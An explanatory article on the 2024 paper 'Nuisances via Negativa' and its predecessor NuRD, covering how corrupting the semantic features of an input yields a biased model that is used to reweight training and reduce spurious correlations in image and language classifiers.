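# "Nuisances via Negativa": removing spurious correlations by corrupting the features that matter

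## Spurious correlations and NuRD, the method the paper builds on

*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), by Puli, Joshi and colleagues, is a machine-learning paper about classifiers that pick up misleading cues from their training data. It proposes destroying the meaningful part of each training input, training a model on what remains, and using that model to correct a second one. If a model can still label an image "cow" after the cow is scrambled, it must be using some other cue, and the second model should learn not to use that cue.

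Aahlad Puli, Nitish Joshi, Yoav Wald, He He and Rajesh Ranganath wrote *Nuisances via Negativa* at New York University, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2024. Puli finished a doctorate in computer science at the university in September 2024, with Ranganath as advisor. The paper is chapter 3 of Puli's thesis, *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (2024), and chapter 2 presents an earlier method called NuRD (Nuisance-Randomized Distillation). The later paper reuses NuRD's vocabulary and its formula for weighting training examples, so it is hard to follow without knowing NuRD.

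### Cows, penguins and the ground they stand on

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell cows from penguins in photographs. The input x is the image, and the label y is what the model must predict, either cow or penguin. In photographs from their natural habitats, cows mostly stand on grass and penguins mostly stand near snow, so the ground alone predicts the animal fairly well, though it may not in photographs taken at a zoo.

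The animal's shape relates to the label in the same way in both places. Such features are called semantic features, or semantics, and are written x*. The background is a nuisance, written z, which means its relation to the label changes between settings. A spurious correlation is a relation between input and label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. The link between cows and grass is spurious in this sense, even though it is real in the habitat photographs and not a statistical fluke.

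Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does nothing to prevent this. It adjusts a model to minimize its average loss on the training data, and that objective does not distinguish hooves from grass. If the background helps predict the label in the training set, a model that uses it gets a lower loss, even when the semantics are plainly visible.

The paper that introduced NuRD, *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), by Puli, Zhang and colleagues, gives other examples of spurious correlations. In film reviews, a director's name correlates with praise during the years when that director makes well-liked films. In chest X-rays, pneumonia correlates with traces of how a particular hospital takes its images. These traces are subtle, datasets rarely record what causes them, and convolutional networks learn them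 easily.

### Datasets that differ in one respect

No method can protect a model against every possible change in the world, so NuRD assumes that the change has a particular form. The training data and any future test data come from a nuisance-varying family, a set of distributions that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label. Each member D of the family has the form

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) × p_D(z | y) × p(x | z, y)

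This factorization describes a photograph as generated by sampling an animal, then a background given the animal, then an image given both. Only the middle factor, the probability of a background given the animal, has the subscript D. The share of cows among the photographs and what a cow on snow looks like therefore stay fixed across settings, while how often cows stand on snow can vary.

*Nuisances via Negativa* includes the semantics, x*, when it writes the same family, as p(y, x*) × p_D(z | y) × p(x | z, x*). This form shows that the relation between label and shape never changes.

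The formula requires the middle factor to be positive, meaning that every background occurs at least occasionally with every animal. It also requires the label frequencies p(y) to be the same everywhere, although Puli and colleagues show how to relax this when the frequencies in the test data are known.

The training distribution is one such distribution, p_tr. The one NuRD would like to have is the nuisance-randomized distribution, in which nuisance and label are independent:

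p_⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) × p_tr(z) × p(y)

Each background is as common as it was in the training data, but it no longer depends on the animal. A cow is as likely to appear on snow as a penguin is, so the background by itself gives a model no information about the animal.

### Step one: reweighting the examples

Usually nobody has data from p_⊥. NuRD's first step imitates it by giving each training example a weight, and the weight comes out of a short derivation. Start from the definition, then multiply and divide by p_tr(y | z), the probability of the label given the nuisance in the training data:

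p_⊥(x, y, z) = p(y) × p_tr(z) × p(x | y, z)

= [p(y) / p_tr(y | z)] × p_tr(y | z) × p_tr(z) × p(x | y, z)

= [p(y) / p_tr(y | z)] × p_tr(x, y, z)

The last line follows because the three factors after the bracket multiply to the training distribution. So weighting each training example by p(y) / p_tr(y | z) makes the training data behave like data from p_⊥. Examples get more weight when their labels are harder to guess from their nuisances.

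Suppose a dataset has 1,000 bird photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 900 of them (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). Since the two labels are equally common, p(y) is 0.5. For a matched image, the background gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the weight is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. For an unmatched image, the probability is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The 900 matched images have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 unmatched ones. Among the images with water backgrounds, the 450 waterbirds have a total weight of 250, and so do the 50 landbirds, so a water background no longer makes either label more likely.

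But 100 of the photographs, a tenth of the total, now carry half of the weight, so the trained model depends heavily on them.

In the example, we can compute p_tr(y | z) by counting. When the nuisance is more complicated than "land or water", NuRD trains a separate network, the weight model, to predict the label from the nuisance. *Nuisances via Negativa* calls any such model a biased model. It is meant to be good at using the nuisance to predict the label, which the main model should avoid doing.

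A flexible network trained to compute the weights can memorize its training set and assign probability 1 to every correct label. The weight p(y) / 1 is then the same for every image in a balanced dataset, so the reweighting changes nothing. Puli and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting, which splits the data into five parts and computes the weights for each part with a model trained only on the other four.

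They also tried a second way to get nuisance-randomized data. They fit a generative model of p(x | y, z), picked labels and nuisances independently, and generated new images from the pairs. This did worse than reweighting on all three image tasks. On the bird photographs, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones.

### Step two: distillation

Reweighting stops the model from relying on features that depend on the nuisance alone, but the model can still rely on features that mix the nuisance with the label, so NuRD has a second step.

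Even when reweighting makes the nuisance independent of the label, a model can learn a relation that reverses in other settings. Suppose the label y and the nuisance z are both numbers, and one part of the input is x1 = y − z plus some noise. In nuisance-randomized data, x1 tends to rise with y, and z only adds noise because it is unrelated to y. A model trained on the reweighted data will therefore use x1 to predict y. But in a setting where z tends to be about twice y, x1 is around −y, so the same model predicts low labels when the true labels are high.

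Puli and colleagues work this through with a second input, x2 = y + z plus noise, and a family of settings in which z is roughly a times y, with a different a in each. When a is 1, z cancels y in x1 on average, so x1 is useless and x2 is close to 2y. A model trained by ERM in that setting relies entirely on x2. When a is −1, the inputs swap roles, so x2 is noise and only x1, which the model ignores, is informative about y. They prove that the model then predicts worse than a forecast that ignores the input and always reports how common each label is. The model trained on nuisance-randomized data (where a is 0) is more robust, but by the same calculation it also does worse than that baseline at, for instance, a = −2 or a = 6.

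Mixed features have a symptom that a training procedure can test for. Someone who knows x1 and then learns z can make a better guess at y, by adding z back. Distillation looks for a representation, written r(x), for which this never happens. A representation is a summary that the model computes from the input before predicting. The requirement is that, in nuisance-randomized data, the nuisance says nothing more about the label once r(x) is known:

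y ⊥ z | r(x) under p_⊥

In the example, r(x) = x1 + x2 qualifies because the z in one input cancels the −z in the other, leaving 2y plus noise.

If a representation satisfies this condition, a model that predicts from it using the relation between representation and label in p_⊥ does at least as well as the base rates on every member of the family. Many representations satisfy the condition, including useless ones, so NuRD selects the one that is most informative about the label in nuisance-randomized data. If one of these representations makes all the others redundant, the most informative one is best on every member of the family. For cows and penguins, the number of legs would be a sufficient representation.

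As an optimization problem, distillation maximizes

E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ × I(y; z | r(x))

with both terms computed on the reweighted data. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the nuisance would still add to the prediction. It is zero when the nuisance adds nothing, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes anything above zero.

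Training on this objective can get stuck at a representation that describes only the background. Such a representation also satisfies the condition, because in nuisance-randomized data the background is unrelated to the label, and so is any description of it. Puli and colleagues therefore use a stricter penalty in practice, I([y, r(x)]; z), which also pushes the representation itself to be independent of the nuisance. They estimate it with a critic, a small network trained to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and nuisance from combinations with a shuffled nuisance. The stricter penalty can rule out the best representation, as it does in a family constructed in their appendix where that representation depends on the nuisance.

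### NuRD against ordinary training

The NuRD paper tests the method on data where the relation between nuisance and label flips between training and test. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, using the reweighting version of NuRD.

| Task | Nuisance given to NuRD in training | ERM | NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Colour | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | Image border | 66% | 83% | 90% |
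| Pneumonia | Image border | 37% | 61% | none |

Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. In the training data, 90% of red images have one label and 90% of green images have the other, while the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape does, so ERM uses it and reaches 90% accuracy on held-out training data. In the test data the colours are swapped, and ERM's accuracy drops to 10%. NuRD reaches 75%, the highest accuracy possible for a model that ignores colour.

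In the Waterbirds data, 90% of waterbirds and landbirds appear on matching backgrounds in training, and 90% appear on mismatched backgrounds in the test set. The reference accuracy of 90% comes from a model that Puli and colleagues trained on data with birds split evenly between the two backgrounds, so NuRD recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

For pneumonia, they mixed two X-ray collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test data reverse this. There are equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so random guessing would score 50%. ERM scores below that. NuRD scores 61%, a clear improvement, but the authors themselves say this is too low for clinical use.

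NuRD is less accurate than ERM on data that resemble the training set: 85% against 91% on Waterbirds, and 75% against 89% on pneumonia. This is expected, because NuRD avoids using a spurious cue that is predictive on such data. When Waterbirds had no spurious correlation and NuRD was given a constant in place of a nuisance, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 88% and 89%.

The Waterbirds and pneumonia test sets have only 400 images each, and ERM is the only method compared. The authors explain that rival methods need data from several settings, or a nuisance that takes only a few values, and these experiments offer neither. That is a fair reason, but the results then show an advantage only over doing nothing about spurious correlations. The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. With λ at 5 instead of 1, a few runs ended near 50% accuracy or with a large penalty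 left over, and the Waterbirds average was 76% even after the authors excluded the runs with a large validation loss.

For Waterbirds and pneumonia, the table lists the nuisance as "image border" because NuRD was given no label such as "water" or "MIMIC". Puli and colleagues hid the centre of each image, where the bird or the lungs usually are, and used the remaining border as the nuisance. They hid the central 196 by 196 pixels of the 224 by 224 bird photographs. On the X-rays, shrunk to 32 by 32, they kept a border 4 pixels wide. The border of an X-ray contains no physiological sign of pneumonia, but it does contain traces of the scanner.

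Cutting off the border and running ERM on the rest of the image didn't help. Accuracy was 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on pneumonia, because water also shows around the bird in the centre and a scanner alters the entire image. NuRD instead uses the border to measure the nuisance. Weights that break the link between the border and the label also break the link between the label and any nuisance in the centre that the border determines. The border's exact width matters little, at least on Waterbirds, where a border twice as wide gave 81% accuracy.

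Once trained, NuRD needs only the image, but during training it needs the nuisance for every example. In each of these experiments, a person had to know what the nuisance was. The digit experiment relied on knowing that colour was the misleading cue, and the bird and X-ray experiments relied on knowing that birds and lungs sit in the middle of the frame while backgrounds and scanner traces reach the edges. Puli and colleagues note in the later paper that nuisance annotations are seldom available. For example, departments within one hospital can use different X-ray scanners, and neither MIMIC nor CheXpert records which one was used. The weight model can't be trained unless someone can name the nuisance, or at least point to where it appears in the input.

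## Corrupting the input so that only nuisances remain

Puli and colleagues prove that if nobody can name the nuisance, no algorithm can in general find it in the training data. Their Theorem 1 covers any algorithm that is given only inputs and labels from one member of a nuisance-varying family. For every such algorithm, there is a family in which a model that uses the semantics is 90% accurate on every member, while the algorithm's model does no better than chance (50%) on at least one member.

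### Two features that look the same

The proof uses a tiny prediction problem. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2, each also 1 or −1. One number is the semantic feature, which equals the label 90% of the time in every setting. The other is the nuisance, which equals the label with probability ρ, and ρ varies between settings. In family A the semantic feature is x1, and in family B it is x2.

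If the training data come from a setting where ρ is 0.9, both numbers match the label 90% of the time. When they disagree, each is right half the time. The training data then have exactly the same distribution in family A as in family B, so an algorithm has no basis for returning different models for the two families, however much data it gets.

It needs to, though. There are only 16 ways to turn two binary inputs into a binary prediction, and Puli and colleagues check all of them on family A with ρ at 0 and at 1. The only rule that beats 50% in both settings is to copy x1. Copying x2 scores 100% when ρ is 1 and 0% when ρ is 0. A mixed rule, which predicts 1 unless both numbers are −1, scores 95% and 45%. So a model that beats chance throughout family A has to copy x1. In family B, x1 is the nuisance, and when ρ is 0 that model is wrong every time. (The values 0 and 1 keep the arithmetic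 simple. Values close to them lead to the same conclusion.)

This is a worst-case result. An algorithm may still do well on cows and penguins, but only if something besides the inputs and labels helps it, such as a built-in preference for a kind of feature that happens to suit the task. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *ZIN* for methods that look for stable features in data pooled from several settings. If the data do not record which setting each example came from, learning the stable features is impossible without additional information or assumptions.

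The additional knowledge can be annotations of the nuisance, which NuRD uses, or several datasets in which the nuisance relates to the label differently. Other methods assume that ERM produces a model that relies on the nuisance. *Nuisances via Negativa* uses knowledge of the semantic features. In the two-number problem, it would be enough to know that x1 is the semantic feature. Someone who wants to detect cows usually knows that a cow's shape matters, even if they don't know what else in the photographs correlates with cows.

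### What counts as a semantic corruption

A corruption is a transformation T(x, δ) of the input, where δ is random noise unrelated to anything else, such as the order of a shuffle. It is a semantic corruption if, for every member p_D of the family,

T(x, δ) ⊥ x* | z under p_D

The definition requires that the corrupted input give no further information about the semantics once the nuisance z is known. Without conditioning on z, this requirement would be too strict. In habitat photographs, grass is evidence of a cow-shaped object, so any corruption that leaves the grass intact also leaves some information about the shape. The definition allows this because the information comes through the nuisance. In the nuisance-randomized distribution, where grass and shape are unrelated, the corrupted input must be independent of the shape even without conditioning on z.

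It follows that the corrupted input adds nothing about the label either:

p_D(y | T(x, δ), z) = p_D(y | z)

Once the nuisance is known, the rest of the input can help predict the label only through the semantics. So a model that predicts the label better than chance from a semantically corrupted input must be using the nuisance.

A useless transformation can satisfy the definition too. Replacing every pixel with random noise removes the cow, but it also removes the grass, and a model trained on the result can only guess. A useful corruption also has to keep what the nuisance reveals about the label, which means that in the training data

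y ⊥ z | T(x, δ)

An untouched image fails the definition because it keeps the features that matter. When a corruption removes those features and preserves the nuisance, p_tr(y | T(x, δ)) equals p_tr(y | z), so a biased model trained on corrupted inputs is as good as one trained on the true nuisance.

In practice the two conditions conflict, because a harsher corruption tends to remove more of the nuisances along with more of the features that matter. Painting out the animal and leaving the rest of the photograph alone would be ideal, but someone would have to outline the animal in every picture. For text it isn't clear what to outline, since the meaning of a sentence isn't confined to a subset of its words. And without nuisance annotations, nobody can measure how close the biased model is to one built from the true nuisance. Puli and colleagues therefore use cruder corruptions that a person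 can choose once for a whole dataset.

### An example with three numbers

In one constructed example, a simple shuffle meets both conditions exactly. The label y is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. The nuisance z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean D × y and variance 1, where D changes between settings. The input is three copies of z, with the sign of the copy in position y flipped. If z is 2 and y is 1, the input is (−2, 2, 2).

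Finding the label requires comparing the numbers. A −2 in the first position could mean that y is 1 and z is 2, but −2 also comes first in (−2, 2, −2), where y is 2 and z is −2. Puli and colleagues use the term "global semantics" for such features, which depend on how the parts of the input are arranged.

Shuffling the three numbers gives (−2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2) or (2, 2, −2) with equal probability, whatever the label was, so the position of the minus sign no longer indicates the label. But the numbers add up to 2 in any order, so the shuffled input still reveals z.

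A model trained on shuffled inputs can therefore learn only how z relates to the label, and that relationship depends on the setting. If D is 1, z tends to be near the label, and when z is 2, the best guess is label 2, with a probability of about 45%. If D is −1, the same z makes label 1 about 97% likely. The position of the odd sign gives the right answer in both settings.

### Shuffling patches and words

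Patch randomization does the same to images by cutting them into square patches and shuffling the patches. This destroys features that extend over several patches, like the arrangement of a cow's eyes, tail and hooves, but keeps features that fit inside one patch, like the colour and texture of grass.

Shuffling smaller patches removes more of the semantics. Cutting a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 112-pixel patches gives only four pieces, and a bird's shape is still easy to make out, while 14-pixel patches give 256 pieces. To measure how much of the semantics survives, Puli and colleagues trained models on shuffled bird photographs in which the background was unrelated to the label. Accuracy fell from 86% on whole images to 64% with 28-pixel patches and 58% with 14-pixel ones. Guessing would give 50%, so even the 14-pixel patches keep a little of the semantics.

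Some semantics are local and can survive patch randomization, which shuffles patches of the image. A small beak, for example, can fit inside a single patch. If the biased model then recognizes the bird by its beak, the main model learns to avoid the beak as if it were a nuisance and becomes less accurate. A nuisance can also be global. If dogs appear with cows more often than with penguins, a dog is a nuisance, but shuffling scrambles the dog along with the cow. The biased model can't detect the dog, so the main model may keep relying on the dog. Shuffling also disrupts nuisances that depend on position. In one of the paper's tests, the colours of the patches around a handwritten digit depend on the patches' positions, so Puli and colleagues did not use patch randomization there.

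N-gram randomization is the counterpart for text. Puli and colleagues apply it to natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The corruption cuts each sentence into runs of n words and shuffles the runs. This can turn "Jon speaks but Bob does not" into "Bob speaks but Jon does not". Both sentences contain the same words, but the original entails "Jon speaks" and the shuffled version contradicts it.

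Shuffling with n = 1 destroys all word order, while larger values keep short phrases together. Both preserve the vocabulary overlap between the two sentences and single words such as "not", which can be a spurious sign of contradiction. Some of the semantics also survives, because individual words carry real meaning. Shuffling does remove nuisances that consist of word order. For example, if a hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise word for word, shuffling breaks up the match.

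### Masking a region or a sentence

Region-of-interest masking sets the pixels in part of the image to zero. Puli and colleagues mask the centre of bird photographs and chest X-rays. One of their tasks is to detect cardiomegaly, an abnormally sized heart. On a 224-pixel-wide X-ray, a square mask more than 154 pixels wide hides the heart completely but keeps the edges of the image, including any traces the scanner left there. NuRD used this border as its nuisance.

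The mask fails if the nuisance lies in the same region as the semantics, because it hides both. It also fails if the animal is off-centre or too large for the mask, since a visible wing or leg still identifies it.

In language inference, the counterpart is premise masking, which deletes the premise and keeps the hypothesis. "Alice sat while Bob stood" entails "Alice sat" and contradicts "Bob sat", but nobody can work out either label from the hypothesis alone. A model that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone is probably using a nuisance.

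Puli and colleagues show why this works with a numerical example. Two coin flips decide the signs of two numbers that both have size z, and the label records whether the signs differ, so (2, −2) has one label and (2, 2) the other. How large z tends to be also depends on the label, in a way that changes between settings. Because the label depends on the relation between the two signs, replacing the first number with 0 is enough to remove that information. The second number's sign alone is unrelated to the label, but its size still reveals z.

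In real datasets, the hypothesis contains many clues to the label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. On six of them, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the models were right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing the most common label. On MNLI, its more varied successor, they scored about 55%, compared with 35%.

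The likely cause is how people made the data. For SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker contradicted it by writing that she is "not" taking money. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as selling the sticks to provide for her family. Hypothesis-only models are still used as biased models, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

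However, not everything a hypothesis reveals is a nuisance. Poliak and colleagues point out that a model may also do well without the premise because it has background knowledge about the world, and they accept that using such knowledge can be a legitimate part of understanding language. Premise masking would treat this knowledge as a nuisance. It also destroys any nuisance that involves both sentences, such as the share of words they have in common.

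### Filtering by frequency and brightness

Shuffling and masking depend on where things are in the input. The remaining two corruptions use other properties of an image. Puli and colleagues illustrate them on X-rays, where the heart is a large bright area with little variation inside it.

Frequency filtering uses a Fourier transform to represent the image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad, smooth areas, and high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. Setting the lowest frequencies to zero damages the heart, which is broad and smooth, but keeps fine detail. In the paper's example image, removing the 56 lowest frequencies is enough to corrupt the heart.

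Intensity filtering sets every pixel brighter than a threshold to zero. It removes the heart because the heart is bright, and keeps the darker parts of the image. In the example, the threshold must drop to 40% before the heart looks corrupted.

Both filters assume that semantics and nuisances differ in frequency or brightness, which is not always true. Some scanners, for example, render the air in the lungs as white. A white lung is broad, smooth and bright, much like a heart, so either filter would probably remove this nuisance along with the heart. It is also harder to guess which frequencies or brightness levels belong to a cow in a photograph. A person can often point to the part of an image that matters without being able to describe it by frequency or brightness.

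### Precursors and alternatives

Several of these operations are older than the paper. Researchers had already trained biased models on the hypothesis alone, and used image borders in NuRD, because they knew that those parts of the input contained the nuisance. Puli and colleagues arrive at the same operations from knowledge of the semantics instead. Inference requires a premise, and an enlarged heart is visible only in the part of the image that shows the heart.

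Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, restricted the biased model instead of its input. They used networks with small receptive fields, which draw on small windows of the image and so pick up texture more easily than shape. They trained a main model to be statistically independent of these biased models. Their conditions for a good set of biased models closely resemble the two conditions on a corruption. Some model in the set should capture the bias, and, given the bias, no model's output should depend on the real signal. They treat these conditions as conceptual tools and don't expect any set of models to meet them perfectly. Puli and colleagues object that the approach works only with very small filters, because a deep network can detect shapes even with filters of 3 by 3 pixels. With patch randomization, the patch size does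 not constrain the choice of network.

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest precursor for images. Qin and colleagues shuffled an image's patches, rotated them, or covered the centre of the image with patches from its edges. People could seldom recognize the results, but vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) often still gave the original class with high confidence. A transformer trained only on shuffled images reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, 5 points below normal training. On artistic renditions of the same classes, it scored 17 points lower than the normally trained model. Qin and colleagues then used the corrupted images as negative examples, training the network either to spread its prediction for them evenly over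 all classes or to respond to them differently than to the originals.

Puli and colleagues take these results to show that only nuisances can predict the label after shuffling. That conclusion is too strong given their own account of small beaks, because a patch that shows fur or an eye may still contain semantics even if a person can't recognize it. The drop on artistic renditions shows that many of the surviving features are unreliable, but not that all of them are.

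Counterfactual augmentation edits the semantics instead of destroying them. It aims to change the label while keeping everything else the same, and trains the model on both versions. This gives the model direct evidence of which features matter, but the examples are hard to make. Turning a photograph of a cat into a matching photograph of a dog requires a convincing dog in the same pose and surroundings, whereas blacking out the cat is easy. For text, researchers often pay people to do the rewriting. An automatic alternative is to find pairs of existing sentences that share most of their words but have opposite labels. This can work for positive and negative reviews, but in language inference few entailed hypotheses contain negation words, so it is hard to find a partner for a contradiction that contains "not".

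### How the theory changed between versions

An earlier draft of *Nuisances via Negativa* already had all six corruptions and discussed the small beak and the dog as limitations. It presented corruption as an alternative to annotating nuisances or assuming that ERM relies on them. The published version adds Theorem 1, which proves that a method needs some knowledge beyond inputs and labels.

The definition of a semantic corruption also changed between the draft and the published paper. In the draft, Puli and colleagues required that the corrupted input depend on the nuisance and add no information about the label once the nuisance is known. The published definition refers to the semantics instead of the label, and it implies the earlier requirement about the label. It no longer requires any of the nuisance to survive, so an image of pure noise counts as a semantic corruption.

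## Using the corrupted-input model to correct the main model

Given a corruption T, the method first trains a biased model to predict the label from the corrupted version of every training input. This model estimates p_tr(y | T(x)). The main model then trains on the original inputs, and the biased model's predictions determine how much weight each example gets. After training, the main model labels new, uncorrupted photographs without the biased model.

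Puli and colleagues took four existing methods that use a biased model to correct the main model, and changed only the biased model's input. Three of them (NuRD, debiased focal loss and product of experts) originally required the nuisance z for every training example. The fourth, Just Train Twice, trains its biased model on ordinary inputs and assumes that this model will rely on the nuisance.

### The substitution in four methods

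In NuRD's weight, p(y) / p_tr(y | z), the corrupted input T(x) replaces z:

weight = p(y) / p_tr(y | T(x))

This makes the label independent of whatever the corrupted input shows, which is ideally the background and nothing else.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in *Just Train Twice* (2021), does not compute a weight from a probability. It trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. The main model then trains on a dataset that contains each of these errors λ times and every other example once, so it minimizes

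λ × (total loss on the errors) + (total loss on the other examples)

Training of the first model has to stop early, because if the model fit the training data perfectly, there would be no misclassified examples to repeat. Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and nuisance where a model does worst. Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and a method that had nuisance labels for the whole training set.

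But an ERM model can use the bird as well as the background. When it does, some of its errors are images of birds that are hard to recognize. Repeating those images changes how shape relates to the label in the training data, which is the one relation that should stay fixed. Puli and colleagues therefore train the first model on T(x), keeping the original values of λ, 100 for Waterbirds and 6 for language inference. With or without a corruption, JTT uses nuisance labels on a validation set to choose its settings.

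*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) describes debiased focal loss (DFL) and product of experts (PoE), which both train the biased model and the main model at the same time. The two models can share parts of a network, but the biased model's loss does not update the shared parts, because the main model would then learn the same biases.

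Write p_b(y) for the probability that the biased model gives the true label, and p_m(y) for the main model's. DFL multiplies the main model's usual loss by a factor that shrinks when the biased model is right:

loss = −(1 − p_b(y))^γ × log p_m(y)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. If p_b(y) is 0.9, the factor is 0.1², or 0.01, and the example adds little to the loss. If p_b(y) is 0.1, the factor is 0.9², or 0.81.

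PoE multiplies the two models' predictions for each label k and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

p_c(k) = p_b(k) × p_m(k) / Σ_j [p_b(j) × p_m(j)]

The loss is −log p_c(y), where p_c is the combined prediction and y is the true label. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the true label 0.9, the combined prediction for it is also 0.9, and the gradient on the main model's score for that label has size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the biased model gives the true label 0.1, the gradient has size 0.9. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

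The rescaling is essential, although the appendix of *Nuisances via Negativa* leaves out the denominator and gives the PoE objective as log p_b(y) + log p_m(y). In that formula, the biased model's term does not depend on the main model's parameters, so the main model would train exactly as in ERM. The original version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues includes the denominator. Puli and colleagues also write that examples the biased model gets right won't contribute to the main model's gradient, which can only be true with rescaling. The omission is therefore probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the experiments.

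The four methods correct by quite different amounts. The table applies them to the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, 900 with a matching background and 100 without. It assumes an ideal biased model, for which p_b(y) is 0.9 on matched images and 0.1 on unmatched ones. The figures are calculated for illustration, and the PoE row gives the training signal for a main model that still assigns the classes equal probability.

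| Method | Each matched image | Each unmatched image | Unmatched share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| NuRD | 0.56 | 5 | 50% |
| JTT, λ = 100 | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| DFL, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 90% |
| PoE, at the start | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |

With these settings, JTT and DFL overcorrect so much that a water background would suggest a landbird. Setting λ = 9 or γ = 1 would balance this data exactly. But real error sets are messier, and Liu and colleagues chose λ for worst-group accuracy on validation data rather than for balance.

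### Why the distillation penalty drops out

The original NuRD also penalizes a representation r(x) if adding the nuisance would still improve predictions made from r(x). The corruption-based version drops this penalty and runs ERM on the weighted examples.

Puli and colleagues justify this with a short argument. T(x) depends only on x and on random noise that has nothing to do with the label. Someone who already has the whole photograph learns nothing more about the bird from a shuffled copy, so

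y ⊥ T(x) | x under p_⊥

If T(x) takes the place of z, the penalty is therefore zero even when the representation is the entire input, r(x) = x.

But this is true of any function of x, so it can't show that the main model is safe from the real nuisance. That also requires the true z to add no information about the label once x is known. The paper guarantees this by assuming that the semantics are an exact function of the input, x* = e(x). If a photograph fully reveals the bird's shape, then the background adds no information about the label in nuisance-randomized data.

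The assumption fails in the example that motivated distillation, where one input was y − z plus noise. Knowing z improves the prediction of y, but having a corrupted copy of the input doesn't. So a penalty based on T(x) would be zero even though the penalty based on z was not, and weighted ERM would keep using the mixed feature. X-rays could have the same problem if a disease and a scanner setting both brighten the lungs and the image doesn't show which one did.

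### How close the weighted data come to the ideal

Let p_T(y, x) be the training distribution after weighting by p(y) / p_tr(y | T(x)), averaged over the random choices in the corruption. Proposition 1 in *Nuisances via Negativa* bounds its distance from the nuisance-randomized distribution:

‖p_⊥(y, x) − p_T(y, x)‖₁ ≤ m × ε

The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 2. The quantities on the right satisfy

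ε² = E[(p_tr(y | T(x)) − p_tr(y | z))²]

m² ≥ E[1 / p_tr(y | T(x))²]

with both averages taken over nuisance-randomized data. So ε is the typical gap between the biased model built from corrupted inputs and the one built from the true nuisance. The other factor, m, is large if the biased model sometimes gives the true label a tiny probability, since such examples get enormous weights. The proof writes the difference between two weights, 1/a − 1/b, as (b − a)/(ab), and then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the gap from the size of the weights.

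If T removes the semantics and keeps all the nuisance's information about the label, ε is 0 and the weighted data match the ideal exactly. Otherwise, the bound limits how much any model's accuracy can differ between the two distributions, because that difference is at most half the L1 distance between them.

The proposition applies only to NuRD's weights. For the copied examples in JTT and the losses in DFL and PoE, the case for corruption rests on the looser argument that a better biased model should give a better correction. The proposition also assumes the probabilities are exact, but a network trained on a few thousand images only estimates them.

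### Three ways for a corruption to fail

Some calculations illustrate how the weights go wrong when a corruption is imperfect. They are not experiments from the paper, and they again assume two equally common labels and backgrounds that match the label 90% of the time.

If the corruption leaves some of the semantics intact, the weights will be wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land, its webbed feet are still visible after the corruption, and the biased model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. The photograph's weight is then 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, when it should be 5. It is one of the few photographs that could train the main model to ignore the background, and it counts for a ninth of what it should. If half of all the birds stayed recognizable and the biased model gave their correct labels a probability of 1, the unmatched photographs would have 37% of the total weight instead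 of 50%. When Puli and colleagues trained NuRD's biased model on intact bird photographs, NuRD's test accuracy was below 70%, close to ERM's.

A corruption can also damage the nuisance. Suppose it hides the bird completely but makes the background look like the wrong one in 6.25% of images. The biased model is then 85% accurate, compared with 90% if it saw the true background. The resulting weights are 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.59 when the label agrees with the apparent background and 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.33 when it doesn't. After weighting, 68% of the data still have matching backgrounds, so a 5-point loss in the biased model's accuracy leaves almost half of the original imbalance.

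In this case m is about 4.8 and ε about 0.19, so Proposition 1 guarantees an L1 distance of at most 0.93. This bound is correct but loose, since the actual distance is about 0.37, with the matched share 0.18 too high and the unmatched share 0.18 too low.

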